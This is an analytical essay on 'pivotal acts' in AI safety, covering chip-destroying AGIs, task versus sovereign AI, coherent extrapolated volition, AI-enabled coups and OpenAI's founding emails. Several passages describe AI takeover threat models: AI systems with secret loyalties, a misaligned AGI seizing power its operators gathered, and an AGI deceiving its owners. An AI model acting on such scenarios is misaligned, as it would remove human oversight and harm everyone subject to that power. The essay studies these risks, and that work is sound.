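Someone who built an aligned AGI and decided to stop everyone else would need a decisive strategic advantage to succeed, meaning a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. Christiano objects in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that many of Yudkowsky's examples combine this "overwhelming hard power" with a fairly limited policy, such as restricting who can have powerful computers. An AI laboratory that could force such a policy on the whole world could also "arbitrarily dictate a new world order". Christiano thinks that existing states would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence.

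A group that used an AGI to design a swarm of tiny GPU-destroying machines would still have the AGI afterward, and could ask it for things the swarm couldn't do. On Yudkowsky's own view, an AGI with one such ability would have related ones too. If it could get machines into guarded buildings on every continent to destroy chips, it would very nearly be able to get them in to destroy other things or kill people. His claim that there are no weak pivotal acts also supports Christiano's case, because it rules out ending the danger with a narrow tool that would give its owners little other power.

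### Power used and power held

The enforcers of a chip ban would take away large AI systems and whatever depends on them, but they could leave elections, property and religion alone. Their power would also include everything else they could tell the AGI to do, even if they never used it. Other governments would have to plan for all of that power, because they can judge a project's abilities better than its intentions, and the intentions may change when somebody new takes charge. A project preparing to destroy the world's GPUs would look much like one preparing to conquer the world until it destroyed the GPUs and stopped.

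The owners could promise to destroy the AGI after using it once. But they would still know how to build another, and they would have to keep some system running to stop people from replacing the chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely, and that a single country could credibly and irreversibly commit, for example, to retaliating after an attack even if this also hurts the country itself. A developer might similarly bind itself by building an AI that enforces the chip ban and refuses every other order, including the developer's own.

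Other people would believe a commitment to use this power sparingly only if they could inspect the AI before it acted. A secret project can't allow inspection, because a government that learned of the plan could stop it. A project that already had the support of several governments could allow inspection, so it would be best able to prove that it will keep the commitment.

The ban also has to end at some point. A commenter on *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* notes that people using the GPUs will try to stop whatever is destroying them, so the system must either have government support or be very hard to stop. Yet once people know how to build aligned AI, somebody must be able to turn the system off, or humanity loses most of the value of the future. A commitment that nobody can cancel is therefore a bad idea, but if the owners can cancel it, outsiders must again rely on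 the owners' good intentions. An outside body could decide when to lift the ban, but it would then hold much of the power.

### Orders from people, or goals of its own

The choice between a task AGI and a sovereign AI is usually about safety, but it also determines who rules afterwards. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a task AGI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a genie, can ask its users questions before and during a job, and its builders can try to limit its abilities to what the job requires. *Task-directed AGI* estimates that building one instead of a sovereign AI might make the problem "insanely difficult" rather than "impossibly difficult".

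The entry also calls moral hazard an "obvious disadvantage" of a task AGI. The builders of a sovereign AI face temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over other people, whereas a task AGI has "ongoing moral hazard as it is used". The hazard continues because a task AGI finishes one job and then waits for instructions, which makes it safer but also gives its operators a new decision about the world's future each time.

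Another political drawback of the safety limits is that the plan requires one group to start with much more power than everyone else. A task AGI that its builders have deliberately restricted can defeat rivals only if the project is far ahead of them, since a less careful competitor would not accept the same limits.

Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* gives the example of directors who use their position to declare themselves "God-Emperors". Adding overseers doesn't remove the danger, because they may be even less trustworthy than the programmers. The entry recommends that the AGI carry out a task only if both programmers and overseers agree, and says each side's veto must work in practice. If the overseers could have the technology rebuilt within a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' veto would delay them by only about a month.

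Requiring both the programmers and the overseers to agree is a sensible rule, similar to requiring two keys to launch a missile. It prevents either group from acting against the other's wishes, but it offers no protection when both want the same thing. It also gives no vote to anyone outside the two groups, which includes nearly everyone a worldwide chip ban would affect.

### Handing the decision to humanity

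Arbital gives the temptations of power as one reason to want a sovereign AI eventually, though not as the first AGI. The proposed goal for that AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defines as what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In a small-scale example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a friend asks for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what was there. A CEV system would do this for everyone alive, on much harder questions, and act only where the resulting wishes agree.

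In Yudkowsky's original account, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight and muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the system to require more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. He later moved these rules out of the starting design so that humanity's wishes could replace them.

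One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind". He wrote that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and tested this with a thought experiment about members of al-Qaeda who are about to build a superintelligence and sincerely don't want to ruin the future. Advising them to adopt Western values would be useless, and they couldn't persuade him to adopt theirs. The only advice each side could both give and accept is to distrust their present selves and include everyone. He concluded that he should follow it too.

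Arbital's plan is a serious attempt to keep the builders from ruling. After a task AGI had removed the immediate danger, people would build a second AI with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as its goal. Members of the project could agree on that goal before anyone knew whom the results would favour.

Critics can still call the installation unilateral, because the builders would choose the procedure and start it without asking anyone. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A commenter on the Arbital page lists several options. The builders could give each living person equal weight, weight people by their present influence, include everyone who has ever lived, or include every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly work out. The commenter doubts that any of these is natural enough to stop people arguing. Equal weights would also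 greatly reduce the influence of most researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to start a fight over the AI.

The difference between a person's actual and extrapolated wishes adds to the problem. Yudkowsky says that in ordinary life, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI that can extrapolate reliably. But someone who objected to having such an AI installed would have only the builders' word that a wiser version of themselves agreed.

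Arbital also describes a way for the builders to keep a veto, in case most people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be monstrous, for instance in favour of owning artificial people as slaves. The AI would work out everyone's CEV, then the CEV of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. The contributors' CEV could accept or reject the general result but not edit it. After a rejection, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the contributors' CEV rejected this as well, the AI would shut down. The veto might prevent a catastrophe, but it would count a few people's wishes twice, once in everyone's CEV and again in the contributors'.

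Checking the result creates a similar conflict. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV system and checked its plans, they might have overruled it in horror because the plans included no glorious deaths in battle. If they had not checked, a programming mistake might have turned their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person look at the plans and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is no. That person could not change the plans in their own favour, but would still decide whether they were carried out.

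Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in one published version of CEV through which well-meaning builders could have given the future to the cruellest 1% of humanity. In that version, representatives of everyone's wishes bargain, and if the talks fail, one randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven scores 1 and a world with nothing in it scores 0, failed talks are worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to anyone else. The other 99% would do better to give the 1% every resource and be left with nothing, which scores 0. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this as more than enough reason to drop the random-dictator rule. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart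 enough to build CEV.

### Three cases compared

Destroying chips, uploading researchers and launching a sovereign AI would leave power in different hands and for different lengths of time.

| Act | Who can check the actor | How long the power lasts | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip destruction | Governments that agreed to it, or nobody if it comes as a surprise | As long as the system keeps working | Mostly, if the operators allow it |
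| Uploaded researchers | Each other, and whoever controls the hardware | As long as the copies run | Only in part: stopping the copies does not recall what they have released |
| Sovereign AI | Its builders before launch, nobody afterwards | Possibly millions of years | Only if the AI's goals permit it |

Destroying chips could still concentrate power, although it looks like the mildest of these acts because people can build new chips. The operators would decide when that could happen, and until then they might own the only working AGI. If they used it to enforce the ban, they would be exempt from their own rule. They would also have an advantage over every other country in medicine, weapons and business, and could become very powerful without threatening anybody. A ban that also applied to its enforcers would avoid this, but they would need a way to enforce it without AGI.

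The main difficulty with the uploads is speed. Arbital's fifty researchers run at 10,000 times normal speed, so if a committee took thirty days to consider one of their reports, they would have worked for about 820 years before it replied. The owner of the computers could pause them until the committee had finished. Pausing is a real check, but it makes the owner the most powerful person involved, and each pause gives up some of the speed that was the reason for uploading anyone. The choice of people also matters a great deal. In the discussion under *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, one participant could think of fewer than ten people they would be really confident in uploading, far short of Arbital's fifty.

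The builders of a sovereign AI would lose their power when they launched it, provided that it did not favour them, because nobody could then redirect it or seize control of it. But the decision they made before launch might last longer than any government has. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursued them for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. CEV is supposed to avoid locking in a mistake, since the AI would replace itself or shut down if humanity's extrapolated wishes opposed it. Cederborg's example shows that this safeguard is limited, because the AI would use the faulty procedure to decide whether that procedure was faulty.

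The safest kind of act for outsiders depends on what they fear most. Someone who fears a human tyrant might prefer a good sovereign AI to a task AGI, but if they expect the builders to make mistakes, they would want them to start with something that people can stop.

### After the act

A chip ban would need continuing enforcement. As algorithms improved and needed less hardware, the enforcers would have to control smaller and smaller computers, so they would need more power over ordinary life ten years after the act than on the day itself. If states took over enforcement, they too would have to monitor more and more computers.

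Supporters hope that people would use the time after a pivotal act well. According to a list of reasons in the discussion of *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, humanity can do science and weigh its options for as long as it needs before committing to anything. Another reason given is that a group able to solve alignment must be unusually competent and sane, and that these qualities go together with being willing and able to spread the moral hazard.

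The correlation may exist, but it seems a weak thing to rely on. Solving alignment is mainly a technical achievement, and the people who solve it may not be the ones who end up in charge. A chief executive or a president could take control of the system soon afterward. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove inconvenient safeguards that others had put in place.

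Even a group of decent people might not take its time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (Cederborg, 2024) describes a case in which almost everything goes right. A group of people have increased their own intelligence, testing each new version of the method on only a quarter of members in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from all competing projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI or to take away a member's vote. The group has a popular proposal for the sovereign AI's goals and plans to study it for as long as necessary.

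The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest version of the method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes. If the group continues enhancing itself, the next generation will probably have different values again. So the most recently enhanced members can secure what they now care about only by getting the sovereign AI launched soon. They are the cleverest people in the group, and probably the most persuasive. They can truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous, because another round of enhancement might produce somebody powerful who hides that their values have changed. The group launches the AI before anyone has properly examined its goals.

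Cederborg calls this internal time pressure and gives a second example that involves no enhanced people. A large population controls the limited AI and needs a two-thirds majority to launch a sovereign AI. The larger side is shrinking. If it has 70% of the vote and loses one percentage point a year, it will fall below two-thirds in a little over three years, and it may prefer a risky launch to none.

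Neither story shows that this would usually happen. Cederborg says that the latest generation might confess and hope for the best, and the first story depends on the group using simple majority rule. Requiring unanimity would have prevented both launches, though it would also have let one person block a good proposal forever. The stories do show that a group that has ended the race with outsiders can still face a race among its own members. Those members also have more to gain from acting first than the group did when it was racing outsiders, since the losers can't start a project of their own.

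### Why people with unchecked power behave worse

Cederborg's characters have fixed goals and act on them sensibly. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) adds in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* that power can change what people want. The title refers to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner control over the world and corrupts anyone who tries to use it for good.

Cotton-Barratt attributes the corrupting effect of power to ordinary incentives and psychology. Most people have both good and selfish desires. Society rewards them for being helpful and punishes them for being cruel, and since it is hard to hide one's motives completely, many people find it easier to become somewhat nicer than to pretend. Somebody with enough power no longer needs the rewards or fears the punishments, and other people stop giving them bad news. They may also have done unethical things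 to gain power and then convinced themselves that these were justified, which makes the next such act easier.

On this account, rivals help keep an AI company honest. If three companies have comparable systems, two can punish a third that behaves badly, and competition to sell their services makes the rest of the world more capable and so harder to exploit. A pivotal act deliberately removes those rivals. The objection would hold even if the people who carried out the act were better than average, because it concerns what happens to people once nobody can correct them.

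Cotton-Barratt also thinks that gaining such power is wrong whatever its owner does with it. Every other country, organisation and person would suddenly live by the owner's permission, much as a slave does under a kind master. A large coalition of nations would be better, but would still lack some legitimacy without the support of its citizens. Whoever held the power would always have a reason not to share it yet, because keeping it leaves more options open. The enforcers of a chip ban would find this reasoning especially convincing, since they could usually point to some unsolved problem in alignment.

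The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt allows that a single leading project may be inevitable or even the best available option. One reply to the psychological argument is that many tyrants were cruel because they feared losing power or wanted more wealth, and an owner of AGI with no rivals might have neither motive. Cotton-Barratt partly agrees, noting that someone with absolute power would at least not have to do anything unethical to get more. But nobody has ever held power that secure, so there is no historical evidence on whether it would make people kinder. The operators of a chip ban would not be that secure as long as other people kept trying to rebuild.

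### A pivotal-act project as a possible coup

Most seizures of power fail if enough people refuse to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how AI could remove this obstacle. They observe that even dictators now depend on others, including soldiers and civil servants, to stay in power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly warns that a small group with highly advanced AI could stage a coup without the many human conspirators once needed. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they identify three ways AI could enable a coup.

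The first is an AI workforce that is loyal only to the leaders of an institution. A task AGI built for a pivotal act would fit this description almost by design, because it does what its operators order. Employees might refuse to help attack other countries' computers, but the project would no longer need their help. The natural safeguard is an AI that refuses to break the law, but destroying other people's chips is illegal almost everywhere, so a project that planned to do so without permission would have to build an AI willing to commit serious crimes on command. The project could try to allow a single exception for the pivotal act, but the operators would then decide what fell under it.

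The second mechanism is secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve the law or a whole company while covertly advancing one person's interests. Davidson and colleagues warn that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, and that leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk. A pivotal act doesn't require secret loyalty. But a project that hides its plans can't easily invite outside auditors, and after the act no rival would have an AI good enough to help detect the deception. The project's honest members would therefore be exposed to this danger along with everyone else.

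The third mechanism is exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. A forcible pivotal act needs this kind of access, since a rival with an equally good system could defend its chips. To reduce the risk of coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that projects share their most advanced systems with several other parties, and that governments buy the AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Neither measure is possible after an act that leaves only one supplier.

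The report distinguishes concentration of power between AI projects from concentration within a leading project, which helps defenders of pivotal acts. An act that stops all other projects makes the first kind nearly total, but power within the remaining project could still be spread out. Hundreds of employees from different countries might each have partial control over the AGI, or courts might have to approve each new task. Cotton-Barratt adds that no single person should control who else has power, since that person could come to control the whole organisation. Such rules would make a personal dictatorship less likely, but they would protect people outside the project less, because those people would still have no way to enforce them.

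All of this assumes that the AI obeys. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the system with the takeover, and they could not easily have people control it at the same time. The operators of a chip-destroying AGI would be in the same position. If they were wrong about its alignment, the AI would hold the power they had gathered, and they would have destroyed the computers that other people might have used to resist it.

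## What planning such an act does to an organisation and its rivals

Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that an organisation can do harm by planning a pivotal act even if it never builds an AGI. This is separate from his objection that the argument for such an act doesn't follow from its premises. He asks readers to imagine an institution that plans to shut down every other AGI project by force as soon as it, or an ally it will choose later, has the means. Until then, which may be years, the institution has to hire and keep staff and live alongside neighbours who may discover its plan.

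Critch was responding to views he had heard. At least a dozen people had told him in earnest that AGI laboratories should shut each other down by force, because otherwise nobody would do it. Others said that some laboratory should melt all the chip factories, but when he pressed them, they said that of course they didn't mean it. He wanted less of this joking too, because it may badly frighten listeners who take it seriously. But he knew of no successful laboratory with such a plan, so he was making a prediction about a hypothetical institution.

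### Hiring, trust and haste

The project would need employees who could adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to distrust neighbouring institutions and struggle to work with them in good faith, until those institutions no longer want to help. This would harm a safety project more than an ordinary company. Christiano's hope that AI will become less dangerous each year depends on every developer adopting better alignment methods, and a developer is unlikely to take safety advice from people who plan to destroy its computers.

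Distrust would also spread inside the project. A handful of friends can feel that it is them against the world, but the feeling weakens as the staff grows and people move to and from other institutions. A new employee who questions the plan sounds like an outsider, and colleagues start to wonder whether that person will betray it. Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a chief executive whose developers are willing to break into other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether they will one day take a copy of the AGI and use it against the chief executive.

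If the project obtained a powerful technology, Critch thinks its members would feel pressure to use it and "finally make a difference" before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. Yudkowsky's premises make this worry more serious. If the lead lasts between three months and two years, every week spent checking the AI's alignment uses up part of it, and even a calm and well-chosen staff would feel that pressure.

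Critch gives no examples of organisations that went wrong in these ways, and most armies and intelligence services spend decades preparing hostile acts without falling apart or attacking at the first opportunity. But they work for governments that can dismiss their commanders, and much of the public accepts that their work is necessary. A private company planning to attack its competitors would have neither advantage, so the comparison partly supports Critch's view that it matters a great deal who holds such a plan.

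### Racing and fear

Critch's other two mechanisms work through rivals. If one company intends to stop all the others, a rival that comes second loses not only sales but also any say over the future and the chance to apply its own ideas about alignment. Critch expects companies facing that loss to grow desperate and take more risks.

Rivals would also be afraid. Employees who change jobs carry news, and a company that learns a competitor is willing to invade its property may fear for its staff's physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure someone. In his June essay, Critch describes another fear, that the company with the plan will destroy the world by mistake. Other laboratories then hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. This can happen even if no laboratory is selfish, because two laboratories that each thought the other careless would both speed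 up, believing they were doing so for everyone's sake.

Keeping a plan secret may not stop it from provoking rivals, since secrets leak and rivals may act on suspicion alone. A LessWrong reader raised a more serious doubt in reply to *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, saying that racing was already over-determined. Companies race for money and prestige, and governments for military advantage. If those motives are enough to make everyone race as fast as they can, one laboratory's intentions add nothing. So it matters whether the fear that somebody else will control AGI has ever made people race who would otherwise have stayed out.

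### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

No leading AI company has announced that it will carry out a pivotal act, so nobody has seen how rivals respond to such a plan. The nearest case is the founding of OpenAI, which is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued the company and the founders' private emails became evidence.

The emails gathered in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begin in May 2015. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI, told Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The comparison may fit better than he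 intended, because the scientists who started the original project feared a German atomic bomb, and the German effort turned out to be far behind.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to AI Directory, Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, recalled a dinner at which Musk asked whether Hassabis was evil. The rivalry affected pay from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

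By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published the correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk wanted most of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen, he would be content with a quarter of the influence.

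On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that this structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk was worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so were they. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He had assured them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they doubted that he would give up control when the time came. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and the discussions were over. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

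These events fit Critch's account of racing quite well. People who feared that a rival would control AGI founded a new competitor, bid up researchers' pay and sought far more hardware. In July 2017 Sutskever listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" as one of OpenAI's needs. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* traces today's arms race to the founders' fear of a single organisation holding AGI, which drove them to seek the capital that then split the team. This probably overstates their role, since Google was already spending heavily before OpenAI existed.

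The emails also fit what Critch predicts about distrust among colleagues. Brockman and Sutskever admitted they had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of damaging the relationship. In the same message they told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. All four men thought that no one person should control AGI, but they still could not agree on who should run the company.

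A suspicion set off the race, though. Musk gave no evidence in his email for the philosophy he attributed to DeepMind, and nobody in these exchanges worries that DeepMind will attack other people's computers. If a vague suspicion is enough to make people start a competitor, an explicit plan to shut everyone else down would presumably alarm them more. But a laboratory can't prevent a race just by having no such plan, because its rivals may not believe that it has none.

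The emails also don't establish that the race made anyone less careful. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety, since it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". The step from racing to recklessness matters most in Critch's argument, and Brockman stated an intention not to take it, whether or not OpenAI later kept to this.

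The founders were never motivated only by fear of a dictatorship, and people in a quarrel over money and status have reason to describe it as one about the fate of the world. In the September email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their decisions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes private notes from 2017 in which Brockman called the situation their only chance "to get out from Elon".

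The parties also chose which documents to publicise. OpenAI released the 2017 emails to discredit Musk's lawsuit. At the trial in spring 2026, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of the company to pass to his children after his death (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but it did not have to decide whether fear of a dictatorship had sped up the race. The emails from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of motive than the testimony, because their writers were not yet trying to win a lawsuit.

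The founders' plans were less open than their principles. In June 2015 Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding what that meant when it wasn't obvious. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science as long as everyone benefited from the results. Musk agreed. There are sensible reasons for both ideas, but someone at DeepMind who read them might have been about as alarmed by OpenAI as Musk was by DeepMind.

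### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk resigned, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

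If every company made this promise and kept it, the leader would have much less need for a pivotal act, because its rivals would stand down by choice. The charter also shows that people who had entered the race out of fear could recognise the danger of racing. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify and when. A few months before the charter, its founders had suspected that the head of DeepMind might become a dictator, so DeepMind, their most advanced rival, would probably not have qualified. The promise also required no sacrifice from OpenAI in 2018, when by its own account AGI was still years away. It is evidence of what the founders thought was right, but weak evidence of what the company would do if it were about to lose.

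A laboratory that planned to destroy its rivals' hardware would lose whatever chance it had that they would stand aside willingly, which would make force more necessary. This seems a better argument for Critch's position than his predictions about staff morale, because it applies even to a project whose staff are loyal and sensible.

### Whether an aligned AGI would correct the plan

Another reply to Critch on LessWrong was that a well-behaved AGI would do what made sense to it. If destroying chips were a foolish plan, an aligned AGI would see this and do something better, so it would hardly matter what its owners had planned while building it.

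This may answer the worry about rash action, which concerns what people do once they have the AGI, but it doesn't address the other four mechanisms, which operate earlier. Musk, Altman and their colleagues reacted to DeepMind in 2015, when nobody was close to having an AGI that could correct anyone. Rivals also can't assume that a competitor's AGI will turn out well, since the debate starts from the fear that it won't. If racing leaves less time for alignment, the plan makes it less likely that anyone will build the wise AGI this reply depends on.

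Even for rash action, the reply works only with some kinds of AI. A sovereign AI with good values might refuse to carry out a bad plan. But Yudkowsky thinks a task AGI is the most feasible design, and its operators could overrule its warnings and go ahead.

### The cost of a taboo

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, objected to both of Critch's essays. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, but he thought Critch was encouraging people to shun the concept of a pivotal act and anyone who speaks well of it. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will need such an act to survive, making the subject disreputable means giving up on humanity in those cases. Bensinger guessed that most people who disagreed with Critch were already unwilling to say so in public.

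Bensinger also argued that avoiding discussion of pivotal acts could itself cause haste, because a project that has never been able to discuss one openly may find at the last minute that it needs one and have to improvise. He thought disaster much more likely in that case than if people had spent decades examining the options. He distinguished between an action that is unlikely to cause harm and one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. When American regulators restricted COVID tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests harmed many more people. Likewise, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may cause no harm itself and still leave the world in danger.

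One critic answered that on LessWrong the stigma instead falls on gentler proposals, which readers there tend to dismiss as unworkable. Bensinger offered a truce in which each side would publicly treat the other's approach as worth evaluating, even if it thought that approach had only a 2–5% chance of being the one that saves the world.

The weight Critch's mechanisms deserve depends on how likely humanity is to survive without the plan. Suppose a planned pivotal act has a 10% chance of working, and that everyone survives if it does. Someone who thinks humanity has a 40% chance without the plan should reject it if racing would cut the chance of survival after a failed attempt to less than a third, because 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4. Someone who thinks humanity's chance is only 5% can ignore racing, because the plan offers a 10% chance even if nobody would survive its failure. Racing can cancel the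 benefit only if the plan is less likely to succeed than humanity is to survive without it.

Bensinger believes that most of humanity's hope lies in somebody carrying out a pivotal act, so he can consistently worry less than Critch about provoking rivals. But great pessimism doesn't by itself justify ignoring the risk of a race, because the act requires an aligned AGI, and a pessimist thinks that nearly impossible too. If the plan has a 1% chance of working and humanity has a 2% chance without it, a race that halves the 2% cancels the plan's benefit.

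Much of what Bensinger wants is compatible with Critch's argument. The mechanisms Critch describes apply to a company that is building AGI and intends to use it for a pivotal act. People who own no AGI can study pivotal acts, compare them and publish their doubts without frightening a competitor very much. But a taboo on the subject could also discourage employees of AGI companies from thinking about it, and those who may one day face the decision are among the people who most need to have done so.

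### Emergency means without AGI companies

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he rejects the idea that AGI developers should be the ones who plan to build these tools.

He accepts Idea A because a method that disables only hardware is much better than bombing a building or manipulating a population. He suspects that well-meaning people reach Idea B by noticing this and then assuming that whoever has the AGI should do the job. He objects to the racing and fear that Idea B would cause, and to the act itself. Breaking into other people's property is risky and frightening no matter who does it, and using an AGI to do it adds the possibility that the AGI is deceiving its owners.

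It makes sense to separate the agency that shuts down AGI projects from the companies that build AGI. The agency gains no market share when it shuts a project down, and AI companies have less reason to race against it. Its tools could also be much narrower than an AGI, so its staff would not control a system that could do almost anything.

The obvious reply is the commenter's complaint that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Idea A doesn't specify who would do the building, and if governments don't believe in the danger, nobody will. But the same commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral acts is harmful, and added that urging them on laboratories one has little influence over may do damage without making the act any more likely. Persuading an AGI company to take on the job and do it well may be as hard as persuading governments, so a person who has given up on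 governments can't simply fall back on Idea B.

Giving governments the job would not remove the fear either. One of Critch's two examples of an emergency is a country building AGI irresponsibly, and that country would know other states had prepared a way to disable its computers. It might protect its hardware, hide it or build the same weapon, much as a threatened company would. It would have less reason to do so if it had helped write the rules for using the devices and could see who was operating them.

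## Pivotal processes carried out by many actors

Critch wants the same change that supporters of pivotal acts want, but he doesn't want one actor to make all of it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he calls the safer state of the world a pivotal outcome. A pivotal act is one person, institution or AI system imposing that outcome. If several states and companies separately put different parts of it in place, he calls this a pivotal distributed process, or pivotal process for short.

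Whether a project is a pivotal act or a pivotal process depends on whether its participants can change what gets built by refusing to take part, not on how many there are. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, but it was one actor with many helpers, because most of them did not know what they were making and a contractor who disliked the project could not have changed its course. The campaign that ended smallpox was closer to a process, because national governments vaccinated their own populations while the World Health Organization coordinated them. The important word in Critch's definition is "separately". A company that hires fifty suppliers to build a shutdown network is still carrying out an act, and so, arguably, is an alliance whose members have handed every decision to a single command.

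### One company's network, or everyone's

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure. A network of emitters could also shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI, using non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to burn out its electronics. Critch admits that the idea needs a lot more detail, but he asks readers to assume that such a network would be enough so that he can discuss how people might build it.

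Suppose first that one company uses an AGI to build the network. To secure the world's software quickly, the company has to repair other people's computers, mostly without being asked. This is hacking, even if the repairs are good. It also has to place emitters near data centres in countries that have not agreed to them. The company writes the rule for what counts as a rogue AI, presumably so that its own AGI doesn't count as one. When the network starts working, all governments learn that a private company can disable their computers.

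Suppose many institutions build it. Chip makers and software companies repair their own products. One state designs the emitters and shares the design, and others install them on their own territory, under their own laws. The first emitters might go into five data centres in two countries. If one fires by mistake, the other countries hear about it before installing theirs.

Critch thinks the second route is safer because the change happens piece by piece rather than to the whole world at once. He grants that getting many actors to produce an outcome is usually harder, but he thinks it is easier in this case. The builders would not keep alarming everyone else, and they would not have to fill a laboratory with AGI developers who think like "villains", a word he takes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He doesn't predict that humanity will succeed at this.

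The claim about safety is convincing for mistakes that show up early and locally. But building piece by piece takes time, and a half-finished network protects people poorly because a rogue AI can run wherever there are no emitters yet. Whether the route is easier depends on whether neighbouring countries trust that nobody will ever move the emitters they see going up across the border.

### Who would run it

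Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked Critch to define "way more secure" and to say whether it meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten the world's software to be provably unhackable, even through hardware flaws. He also asked who would operate the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote of a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who resisted, so as to spare civilians. He also asked who would control the drones and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He referred Critch to George Orwell's "Politics and the English Language", an essay about how vague language can hide unpleasant facts.

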